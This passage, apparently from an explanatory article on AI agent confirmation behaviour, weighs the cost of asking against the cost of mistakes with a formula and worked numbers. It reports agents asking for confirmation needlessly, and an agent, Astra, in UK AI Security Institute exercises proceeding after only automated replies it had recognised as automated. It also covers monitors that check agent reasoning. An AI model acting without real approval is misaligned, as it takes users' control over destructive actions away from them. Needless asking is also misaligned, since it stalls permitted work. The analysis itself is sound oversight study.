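OpenAI has also built a test for agents asking for confirmation when the task is clear and no policy requires it. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI uses it to check whether a monitor can recognise this behaviour from the model's reasoning, so the score doesn't show how often the models ask unnecessarily.

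The right amount of asking depends on what a mistake would cost. If p is the probability that the user doesn't want an action, L is the cost of taking it anyway, and c is the cost of the interruption, then asking is worthwhile when

pL > c

Suppose answering a question takes the user two minutes. If undoing an unwanted edit takes an hour, the agent should ask when the chance that the edit is unwanted exceeds 1 in 30. If an unwanted action could destroy data that would take 1,000 hours to rebuild, the agent should ask when the chance exceeds 1 in 30,000. The agent in the online shop could therefore reasonably fix the rounding function without asking, but it should ask before deleting a database, even if it is almost certain the user would approve.

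A confirmation policy that names particular actions can target questions better than a general increase in caution. Based on the rates in the replayed sessions, replacing Sol with Astra would prevent about 72 severe actions in 100,000 tasks. If, hypothetically, the change also added one needless question to 1% of tasks, users would answer 1,000 extra questions, or about 14 for each severe action prevented. That might be worthwhile if the actions would have destroyed data, but not if most of them would have been easy to undo. Users who get too many questions may also start approving actions without reading what they are asked.

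Asking also helps only if the agent waits for an answer. In the UK AI Security Institute's exercises, Astra often tried to get the user's permission for certain actions, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of those cases, its reasoning showed that it had recognised the messages as automated. More training to ask questions wouldn't have helped there, because the agent had already asked.

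Monitoring involves the same compromise. OpenAI made the first safeguards for its long-running model deliberately conservative and has since adjusted them to interrupt users less often. The company says this did not weaken them, but gives no figures for how many interruptions it removed or how many violations the safeguards still catch.
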